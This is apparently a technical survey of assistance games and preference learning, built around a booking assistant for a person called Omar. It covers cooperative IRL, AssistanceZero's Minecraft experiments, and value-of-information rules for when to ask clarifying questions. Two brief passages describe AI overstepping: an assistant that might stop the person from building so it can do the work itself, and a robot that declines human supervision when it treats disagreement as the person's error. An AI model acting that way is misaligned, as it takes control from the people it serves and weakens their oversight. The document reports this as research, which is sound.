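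Suppose the assistant will help with several of Omar's free afternoons, and that he loses 3 points to effort whenever he arranges an outing himself. The assistant can book the small museum every time, for an average of 5.75 points. Or it can let Omar choose among the three outings on the first afternoon and use his choice to decide what to book for the remaining afternoons.

| Number of afternoons | Book the small museum every time | Stand back once, then book |
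|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 11.49 | 11.69 |
| 10 | 57.47 | 70.65 |

For a single afternoon, the mean-reward policy does best. For two or more, the assistant should let Omar choose first. There is a 41% chance that he will pick the large museum, which would make the assistant 98% sure of candidate A. On average, letting him choose first raises the value of each later booking from 5.75 to 7.37.

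Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for a person with fixed habits is equivalent to solving such a POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built on this result in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

### Waiting, keeping options open and asking later

Shah and colleagues also used a simulated kitchen to illustrate what an assistant gains by learning while it acts. A robot that doesn't know which pie someone wants can make the pastry first, since every pie needs it, and leave the filling until the person is there to tell it. If it doesn't know where the person throws away wormy apples, it can wait to ask until it finds one. It can also work out from what someone does in the kitchen whether they are making a cake or a pie, without a separate teaching session. A two-phase system can repeat its phases, but it doesn't plan its actions around what it will learn later.

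*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) works out the case in which the assistant learns nothing until some time t and then learns the reward exactly. The best plan maximises

expected reward before t + γᵗ × average over θ of the best value still achievable from the state at time t

The second term measures how well the assistant could still serve each reward the person might have. Suppose Omar will phone at noon to say what he wants, and the assistant must choose where he has coffee until then. From a café beside the small museum he can reach only that museum, so the afternoon is worth 5.75 on average. From the central square he can reach all three outings, which raises the average to 7.87. The square is the better choice unless its coffee is worse by more than 2.13 points. This difference equals the expected regret of booking the small museum, because the phone call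 would remove all the uncertainty that causes that regret.

### Helping someone reach a hidden goal

Alan Fern and colleagues proposed one of the earliest general models of this kind in 2007. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller version. A person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook, from a known list and then takes turns with an assistant that sees everything except the goal. Fern and colleagues call this a hidden-goal MDP.

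Fern and colleagues prove that planning for an assistant that learns while it helps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. This means that in the worst case it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, and the hidden goal is one clause of a formula. The person sets their variables at random, so the assistant is certain to succeed only if it has a strategy that satisfies every clause. The puzzle is to decide whether such a strategy exists.

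People who want help usually reveal their goal through their actions, so Fern and colleagues also study an easier case, the helper-action MDP. Before each step, the assistant offers to help with one action. The person accepts if the action suits their goal, which saves them some effort, and otherwise carries on with no penalty. The assistant's regret is the number of offers the person turns down.

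A short-sighted rule does well here. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still possible and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, had already proved that its expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal prior, in bits:

1. Suppose the person turns down an offer and does something else. The true goal must suit the action they took and not the one on offer.
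2. The offered action suited at least as much of the prior probability as the action they took. The goals that remain therefore have at most half the probability that the list had before.
3. After n refusals, the remaining goals have a total prior probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g is one of them, so n is at most −log₂ P(g). Averaging this over all the goals gives the entropy.

With 226 equally likely folders, for example, the assistant makes at most seven wrong offers before it knows where the user is going. If the assistant's prior is wrong, the bound grows by the divergence between that prior and the true one. No assistant can do much better in general, because in some problems every assistant's expected regret is at least half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals.

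The proof assumes that each refusal rules out some goals for certain. Omar sometimes picks the worse outing by mistake, so his choices never rule out any goal for certain, and the bound doesn't apply to him.

### Doors, recipes and folders

For problems outside this friendly case, Fern and colleagues score each action by its average Q-value over the possible goals:

score(a) = Σ P(g | observations) × Q_g(s, a)

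Q_g is the Q-value when the assistant knows the goal is g. The score therefore assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. On Omar's ten afternoons, an assistant using this score would plan as if it will know his reward from the second afternoon on, whatever happens on the first. It would book the small museum, learn nothing and make the same mistake the following week.

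The rule works better when people reveal their goals as they go. Fern and colleagues tested it with 12 computer science students on two computer games. In one, the player crosses a grid of rooms to fetch an object, and the assistant tries to open the right door at each step. In the other, the player cooks one of eight dishes while the assistant fetches, mixes and heats ingredients. In a third test, which used records of 810 times someone had opened or saved a file, the assistant suggested three folders at a time to a simulated user.

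| Task | User | Effort without this assistant | Effort with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening doors | 12 students | 750 actions | 339 actions |
| Cooking | 12 students | 3,188 actions | 1,175 actions |
| Finding a folder | Simulated | 2.6 clicks on average | 1.23 clicks on average |

In the door game, the assistant saved 55% of the actions, averaged over trials. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In both games, savings are measured against the fewest actions that would have reached the goals without the assistant, so the real saving was probably larger.

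The 2.6 clicks are for the standard Windows menu. A folder predictor from earlier research needed only 1.37. Fern and colleagues improved on it by considering every folder, including new ones, and by revising the suggestions whenever the user ignored them.

With simulated players, planning several steps ahead raised the saving in the door game from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. It made no clear difference in the kitchen.

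### When the person acts so as to teach

In Fern's model, the person is part of the environment and behaves the same way whatever the assistant believes. But Omar might choose more carefully if he knew that his assistant was watching, because a bad choice could affect later afternoons too. Suppose A is true and he picks the small museum on the first of his ten afternoons, as he would about 12% of the time if he were thinking only of that day. The assistant would then book it for the other nine, and he would lose 36 points on top of the 4 he lost on the first.

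Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this reason into their model, cooperative IRL. It is an assistance game, so the person is a second player instead of part of the environment. The person and the robot share the reward, and both do better once the robot has learned it, so neither needs an extra incentive to teach or to learn.

In one example, a person makes two items, which can be staples or paperclips, and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.48, the person slightly prefers staples, so an ordinary demonstration would be two staples, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes it is watching an ordinary demonstration then makes 90 staples, bringing the total to 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04 at first, but the robot infers that they like both equally and makes 50 of each, bringing the total to 51.

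For this robot, one of each is the better demonstration when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Over all values of θ, the average gain from teaching is only about 0.3 out of 69, because most people in this example have a clear preference that an ordinary demonstration already conveys. Teaching can help more when there is more to convey. In another of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a map has two areas of high reward. A person who wants to teach the robot visits both, because an expert demonstration leads to only one and the robot learns little about the other from it.

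General problems in which two players have different information are far harder than POMDPs, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies here reduces to solving a POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a situation and a reward. They also prove that the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ, not the whole history.

The reduced problem is still large because, at each step, the planner has to choose an action for every reward the person might have. With three outings and three candidates, Omar has 3³ = 27 such plans, and with 20 candidates he would have about 3.5 billion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this exponential growth without losing the optimal solution. Because the person already knows everything relevant, the planner can work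 out the person's best action separately for each reward. The same change lets the planner model people who make mistakes. In the larger problems they could then solve, the simulated people taught the robot through their actions, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

The optimal pair of policies is the best that the two could achieve if they agreed on it in advance. Omar and his assistant have never agreed on one, and several pairs may be equally good.

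### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier tests of assistance games had about ten possible rewards or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. They gain 1 point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

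The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. A policy trained this way could easily build a known house, but it barely helped when the house was unknown. Early in training, the assistant put most of its blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues remark that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

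Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choice. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible moves before choosing one. AlphaZero needs to know the rules for winning and what each move leads to. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden reward. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

1. a probability for each type of block at every location in the finished house
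2. a prediction of the person's next action
3. a probability for each of the assistant's own actions
4. an estimate of the points still to come

The first two outputs let the program simulate what would happen after each possible action. The search returns better action probabilities than the network's third output, and training moves that output towards them. The program can score an action using separate probabilities for each location because the points add up over blocks, much as the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. In tests, the trained network did as well without the search as with it.

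Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants they had built to resemble common products. One predicts what a person would do next and acts when it is confident, like an autocomplete tool for programmers. The other starts from that predictor and learns to imitate a human expert assistant, which is how chatbot training usually begins. The first three columns come from 1,000 houses built with a simulated person, and the ratings come from a study with real players.

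| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant | Players' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitator | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

In the study, each player built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. Players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several praised how it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too tall, the assistant would remove the other extra blocks.

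The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, so more data might have narrowed the gap. The researchers didn't test the further training on human ratings that chatbots usually receive, because people would find it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The players were building a house that someone else had chosen, so the study tests whether the assistant can infer a precise plan, which is easier to define than what Omar wants from an afternoon.

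### Learning a shared code over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference, which may differ from the previous round, and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

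The two have to develop a code in which each of the person's actions tells the assistant how to respond. Suppose Omar's mood each week is equally likely to match A, B or C, and he can send only one of two signals. If the assistant knew his mood, it could average 7.33. With two signals it can offer at most two different outings, and the best possible average is 6. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance against this second kind of figure, the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

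regret = (1 − 1/e) × total reward of the best pair − total reward earned

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, so the algorithms eventually earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Efficient algorithms can guarantee this share because the problem has diminishing returns. Being able to book the park would add 3.33 to Omar's average if the assistant could otherwise only leave him at home, which is worth 0, but only 1.33 if it could already book the small museum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share here unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

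The regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. If the person and the assistant share a codebook from the start, the bound improves to T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.1 per round without a shared codebook and 0.01 with one.

The person's side of the algorithm works out a joint plan for both players and rarely changes it. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms that adapt quickly after a change. This division makes the proof possible, but it also means the theorem covers only people who follow the prescribed algorithm, which limits how far it applies to real people. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, so Omar would have to rate each outing. A booking assistant that received honest ratings could learn a good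 deal without any code.

### Reading a signal in a single step

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask when one action can be enough. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding the last two blocks to a tower that is two blocks high. The person wants either a tall shape, with one block on top and one at the side, or a squat shape, with both blocks at the side. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

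Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for the squat shape and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the squat shape would always do that. Someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block, so an ordinary IRL robot expects them to choose the side half the time. Its probability for the squat shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. Starting with a block on top wouldn't have helped either, because the robot would then add one at the side. Whenever the robot's starting probability for the squat shape is below one third, a person who wants that shape cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes they are.

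Lazarski and Fisac solve the problem by having the robot reason through four steps:

1. A person working alone would choose any block that suits their goal.
2. An ordinary IRL robot would interpret the action on that basis and respond, with occasional mistakes.
3. A person who foresees that response would choose the block that leads to the best result.
4. The robot assumes that it is dealing with the person in step 3.

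If the person wants the tall shape, placing a block on top makes the goal obvious, while placing it at the side leaves the robot uncertain. With the robot's rationality parameter in step 2 set to 1, the expected totals are 1.76 for the top and 1.20 for the side, so the person should start on top. A block at the side therefore signals the squat shape. After seeing one there, the robot's probability for the squat shape rises to 1 if it assumes a perfectly rational person and to 0.86 if it assumes a β of 5, but stays at about 0.4 if it assumes a β of 1.

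*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, from 2017, had already described how a person with a robot partner gains by acting informatively. Lazarski and Fisac add that a single round of this reasoning solves the whole game optimally if every goal has its own signal and sending that signal doesn't reduce the person's reward. Finding the solution then takes as little computation as planning with a known goal. The condition fails when there are more goals than actions. For example, Omar's choice between the small museum and the park can't distinguish three candidate goals, however well he and the assistant reason about it. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only on simulated block-building.

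### What if the assistant has the wrong model of the person?

The main objection to assistance games is that the solution is only as good as π, the model of how the person acts. An assistant that plans many steps ahead relies on this model both to interpret what the person has done and to predict how they will respond. Chan and colleagues found that the wrong model of someone who is still learning can make help worse than no help.

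Laidlaw and colleagues reply by learning the model from data. They recorded five people building houses and compared eight simulated builders with them. The table shows three of the eight. A model has lower prediction error when it assigns higher probability to what people did.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly rational (PPO, close to the Boltzmann model) | 12.2 | 99% |
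| Imitates the recordings | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The nearly rational builder was far too fast and predicted people badly, which is a reason for caution about any assistant that relies on the Boltzmann formula. The imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated. The builder that combined imitation with planning was almost as accurate and worked at a realistic speed, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant. They also tested assistants with simulated people who weren't used in those assistants' training, and most of the assistants still reduced the person's work. The ratings from real players are better evidence that the approach can tolerate some error in the model of the person, at least for building a house from a plan.

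Lazarski and Fisac give a different reply to the worry that a robot may see teaching where none was intended. They argue that their robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, even if its model of them is wrong. This seems right about control but not about average performance. Suppose the people in the tower example never think about signalling. Half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side, and the robot will then build the squat one. If the squat shape has a probability of 0.25, the robot gets 37.5% of towers wrong, while the ordinary IRL robot gets only 25% wrong. However, people can prevent their robot's mistakes by learning to start on top, whereas no action would prevent the ordinary robot's mistakes.

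The assistant can also allow for error by leaving the person in charge. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action that the person may stop. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot always accepts their supervision, since they would stop only a bad action. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot accepts supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what they want. A robot that relies on a point estimate treats every disagreement as the person's error. Even a robot that represents its uncertainty may still prefer to act without supervision if it is only slightly unsure and the person is very unreliable.

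## When is a question worth the person's time?

Omar's assistant still has to book his afternoon, and its posterior is still 0.468 for A, 0.063 for B and 0.468 for C. It can book the small museum now, which is worth 5.75 points on average, or ask him a question first. The answer might lead to a better booking, but every question takes some of his time, so the assistant has to estimate what an answer would be worth before asking.

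### The value of an answer

The value of information (VoI) of a question is the expected improvement in the outcome of a decision because the answer arrived first. The idea comes from decision theorists of the 1960s, including Ronald Howard, whose paper *Information Value Theory* appeared in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants built on language models:

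V(b) = max Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) × V(b_y) − V(b)

U(θ, a) is the reward of action a if candidate θ is true. V(b) is the expected reward of the best action under the posterior b. The second sum runs over the possible answers y to question q, and b_y is the posterior after answer y.

Suppose the assistant asks Omar whether crowds bother him, and he answers accurately. He says yes if C is true and no if A or B is true.

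| Omar's answer | Probability | Best booking | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds bother him | 0.468 | Small museum | 6.00 |
| Crowds don't bother him | 0.532 | Large museum | 9.05 |

The average over both answers is 7.62, so the question is worth 7.62 − 5.75 = 1.87 points. The assistant should ask it if the interruption lowers Omar's reward by less than 1.87 points. Arranging an outing himself lowers his reward by 3 points, so a one-word reply probably lowers it by much less than that.

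Asking "museum or park?" is worth far less. The assistant would book the park if he said park and the small museum otherwise. He would get 6 points either way, an improvement of only 0.25. No question about the outing can be worth more than 2.13, the expected regret of booking the small museum, because that is all he can expect to lose from the assistant's uncertainty.

The question's value also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the assistant instead treats Omar's reply as a Boltzmann-rational choice between the small museum and the park, with β at 0.5, the question is worth nothing because both replies lead to the same booking. Even a reply of "park" would return the three candidates to a probability of one third each, and the small museum would still have the best average, at 4.67 against 3.33 for the park.

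Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty from the value of information (VoI) of each possible question. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. When no question has a positive net value, the assistant acts. Recommender systems used VoI similarly before language models. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes it as a useful guide to when a system should stop asking questions.

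### Why a free answer cannot hurt

If the assistant's model is correct and the question costs nothing, asking cannot lower the expected reward:

1. Let a₀ be the best booking before the question. After any answer, the assistant can still book a₀, so V(b_y) is at least the expected reward of a₀ under b_y.
2. The posteriors after the different answers, weighted by the probability of each answer, average out to the current posterior b. The expected reward of a₀, averaged over the answers, is therefore still V(b).
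3. The average of V(b_y) is therefore at least V(b), so the VoI is never negative.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives this proof for programs that choose which calculation to run next, and the same argument applies to questions. The argument also shows that a question's VoI is zero if a₀ remains the best booking after every possible answer.

Step 2 fails if the assistant misjudges how people answer. Suppose some people who can't bear crowds say they don't mind them, to seem easygoing. An assistant that believes every answer sends these people to the large museum, where they get −20 instead of 6. If more than about 15% of people who can't bear crowds do this, asking leaves Omar worse off on average than not asking. An assistant that knew the true percentage would book the small museum whatever he said, so asking would neither help nor harm him.

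### Information that changes nothing

Expected information gain, used earlier as an acquisition function for choosing demonstrations and comparisons, can rank questions very differently from VoI. Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether Omar prefers tea or coffee, or whether he would like a cheese or an egg sandwich to take with him. In each case the two options are equally likely, and the right sandwich is worth 0.1 points more to him than the wrong one.

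| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee? | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese or egg? | 1 | 0.05 |
| Do crowds bother you? | 0.997 | 1.87 |
| Museum or park? | 0.34 | 0.25 |

An assistant that maximises information about Omar's tastes would ask about tea first, although his answer would not affect the outing. It could avoid this by counting only information about which action is best. But the sandwich question provides a full bit of that information, yet is worth almost nothing because a wrong guess would hardly matter.

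Tuisov proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In some problems, the option with the highest information gain has only a tiny fraction of the best available value. But if the possible losses are bounded, an answer that carries very little information can't be worth much. The two measures coincide when the final task is to state probabilities and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth.

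Another common rule is to keep asking until the assistant is confident enough, but this doesn't account for how much a wrong choice could lose. If Omar says that crowds don't bother him, the assistant is 88% sure of A. With a 90% threshold, it would go on to ask about parks, a question now worth only 0.48. If it had instead started out 95% sure of A and 5% sure of C, it would pass the threshold and book the large museum without asking about crowds, although that question would be worth 1.3 because there is a 5% chance of losing 26 points.

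Dong and colleagues tested VoI against confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions in four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. VoI matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which varied the penalty for asking a question. In a mixture of the two guessing tasks, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Unlike a threshold, VoI doesn't need new tuning for each task and penalty.

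### When the request is in ordinary language

Omar's assistant has a list of three candidate rewards and a table of values. Someone who types "plan me a nice afternoon" supplies neither. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to fill in the missing parts. Their method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), repeats these steps at each turn of a conversation:

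1. The model proposes several hypotheses, written in plain language, about what the user wants. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. It drafts an answer or a plan and scores the draft against every hypothesis. The weighted average is the expected reward of acting now.
3. It drafts several questions. For each one, it plays the part of a user under each hypothesis, writes a likely reply, updates the weights and estimates how well it could act afterwards.
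4. It asks the best question if the value of asking exceeds the value of acting. Otherwise it acts.

The two values in step 4 are

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

value of acting = expected reward now + expected reward of acting again after a correction − expected cost of the correction

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected value after an answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. Subtracting it would not change the decision.

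In the first experiment, the penalty for a message depended on its length. The user set one limit on how many words they were willing to read in a message and another on how many they were willing to write. A message within its limit had no penalty. Beyond the limit, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1, equal to the highest possible reward, at twice the limit.

REVOIR solves an assistance game approximately by looking only one step ahead, because solving the full assistance POMDP is impractical when both the goals and the messages are in ordinary language. It can therefore miss questions that are useful only in combination. For example, seeing Omar make a single Boltzmann-rational choice between the small museum and the park is worth nothing. But if he made that choice on two separate occasions and picked the park both times, the park would become the best booking. The two choices together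 are worth 0.14, but an assistant that looks one step ahead has no reason to ask for the first.

### Corrections as a substitute for questions

The second part of the value of acting applies when the user can correct a mistake. Earlier researchers who studied clarifying questions usually assumed that the conversation ended when the assistant acted.

Suppose a question loses Omar 0.5 points, so asking about crowds leaves him with 7.12 on average. The assistant could instead book the small museum and let him switch to another outing, which would also lose him 0.5 points. There is a 53% chance that he would want to switch, so booking without asking leaves him with 7.87 − 0.53 × 0.5 = 7.61 on average, which is better than asking. He has to make a correction only when the booking is wrong, and the assistant then learns exactly what he wants. Asking becomes better if a change loses him more than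 about 1.4 points, perhaps because the museum charges a cancellation fee.

To save computation in the first experiment, REVOIR uses 1 minus the weight of the most probable hypothesis as the chance of a correction, instead of estimating that chance separately for each hypothesis. This would also give 53% for Omar.

### Answering ambiguous questions

The first experiment used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has had several film and television versions. One language model simulated a user with one meaning in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

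The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. In ReAct, a widely used prompting method, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions and decides when to ask. The entropy-threshold method uses REVOIR's hypotheses but asks questions until their weights are concentrated enough. The information-gain method is the same as REVOIR except that it uses uncertainty reduction in place of task reward. Both REVOIR and the information-gain method had limits of 200 words for the assistant's messages and 100 for the user's.

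| Method | Questions when corrections were impossible | Score | Questions plus corrections when they were possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

The interactive methods differ little in score. Even a model that had seen the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. REVOIR's main advantage is that it interrupts the user less when corrections are possible. It was the only interactive method that needed fewer messages from the user in total with corrections than without them. This held at every word limit except the smallest, where the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

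Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning would lead models to ask better questions. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, at five levels of reasoning effort. The model asked very few questions above the "low" setting, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra effort to improve an answer based on one interpretation instead of considering whether they had understood the user.

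When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every interactive method, including REVOIR. It handled the ambiguous film question by listing the actors from several versions, and the judge didn't penalise the extra length. When a reply is quick to read, covering every meaning can be better than asking which one the user intended. Omar's assistant can't do this, because Omar can go on only one outing.

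### Cooking to someone's taste

The second experiment was closer to Omar's situation. In ADAPT, a simulated household with more than 230 objects, a robot prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods below used Llama-3.1-70B. The ranges cover two groups of simulated people, those whose preferences were available as training data or examples and those whose were not.

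| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, a model fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. The fairest comparison is for people whose preferences neither method had seen. REVOIR satisfied 56% of those preferences, and the fine-tuned model satisfied 43%. The 59% score comes from a test in which the person's own preferences were among the examples. REVOIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could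 ask at any point.

How REVOIR represented its beliefs mattered at least as much as its rule for asking questions. The results in the table come from a version that gives each possible preference its own probability, so it can ask about a single uncertain preference. Another version used the same rule but put weights on complete sets of preferences, which meant the model had to guess a whole set correctly. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct.

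### Making use of the answer

An answer helps only if the assistant can act on it. Grand, Pepe and colleagues studied this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), using a version of the board game Battleship. On each turn, a player either asks a partner a yes-or-no question about the hidden ships or fires at a square. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had language models play under the same limits of 15 questions and 40 shots.

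They first had each model draft several questions and ask the one with the highest information gain. The questions became much more informative, but the targeting scores of the two weaker models rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were getting better answers without turning them into better shots. The researchers then used the probabilities to choose the shots as well, and to decide when to ask. The rule was to ask if

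0.95 × expected chance of a hit after the answer > chance of a hit now

With all three changes, Llama-4-Scout, one of the weaker models, raised its score from 0.37 to 0.76 and beat the human players in about 82% of matched games. The rule also spread the model's questions over the game. Without the changes, the model tended to ask all 15 questions at the start, while people and the stronger GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later.

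REVOIR also needs to be able to act on an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that if an assistant would act the same way whatever it learned, no answer can improve its expected reward.

### What a question costs a real person

Both REVOIR experiments used simulated users. To check the simulation, nine people read recorded conversations from the first experiment and decided whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where the simulated user was dissatisfied. Real users might therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulated users did, partly because people can accept a wrong answer that looks right. The main results did hold when inattentive simulated users dismissed a fifth of the questions.

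The penalty for asking is less realistic. In the first experiment, REVOIR penalized questions by their length, but *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) found that length is a poor guide to how tiring questions are. Two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. They judged the conversation with more words in its questions to be more tiring only 57% of the time, close to chance, but the one with less worthwhile questions 74% of the time. A question seemed less worthwhile if, for example, the user had already answered it or the assistant could have looked up the answer. Omar might be more bothered by a short question about something he had just said than by a long one about crowds.

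Zhang and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule, a fixed limit on the number of questions. Across eight language models and four customer-service tasks with simulated users, limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73%. The models kept 86% to 94% of their total reward, but they could earn much of that without asking anything. They kept only 49% to 80% of the reward that questions had added. A rule adapted from Dong and colleagues' method compared a question's estimated information gain with a threshold. It did not reduce the burden and slightly lowered the reward, which is stronger evidence against that shortcut than against a full VoI calculation.

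Stronger models may need less help deciding what to ask. In a telecom task without a limit, GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7 questions, while the much newer GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points from 1.6 questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR only with older or smaller models, so its advantage might be smaller with the best current ones.

In an online study of participants in the United States, *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that people most often preferred a direct answer over a follow-up question and thought it more natural. They were more open to questions when they had asked for advice or for help with creative work. The study's questions were meant to stimulate thought, so people may react differently to a question that the assistant needs answered.

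The choice of questions can also make an assistant look worse than it is. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot maximising information gain may show people options they don't like, even when it has nearly learned their preferences. People then see no progress, although the robot's estimate is improving.

### How close is this to a reward posterior?

REVOIR's weighted hypotheses serve the same purpose as Omar's posterior, but the assistant arrives at them differently. Omar's three candidates are fixed, whereas a language model generates REVOIR's hypotheses and can discard some and add others at every turn. This lets REVOIR consider a wish that no designer listed, but makes the probabilities depend on what the model proposes. In the first experiment, the model rescored the entire conversation at each turn instead of multiplying likelihoods. Scores of 8, 1 and 8 for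 Omar's three candidates would give weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, much like his posterior. After a second museum visit, however, Bayes' theorem reduces B to 0.009, and the model would match this only if it lowered B's score to about 0.15 out of 10. The best version in the cooking experiment added a score for each new message to a running total, which is closer to a Bayesian update.

The experiments measured the quality of answers and meals, so they don't show whether a hypothesis with a weight of 0.5 is right half the time. The hypotheses in the first experiment are about what a single request means, and would not help the assistant with a new one. But a preference for non-dairy milk carries over to other meals, so the beliefs in the cooking experiment are more like a reward function.

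An earlier method, OPEN, is closer still to Bayesian IRL. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate Bayesian program kept a distribution over the features' weights and updated it from the reader's answers with the Bradley–Terry model. The program chose each comparison by information gain, and GPT-4 turned the comparison into an ordinary question. The distribution is a reward posterior for one-step choices, learned from answers instead of behaviour.

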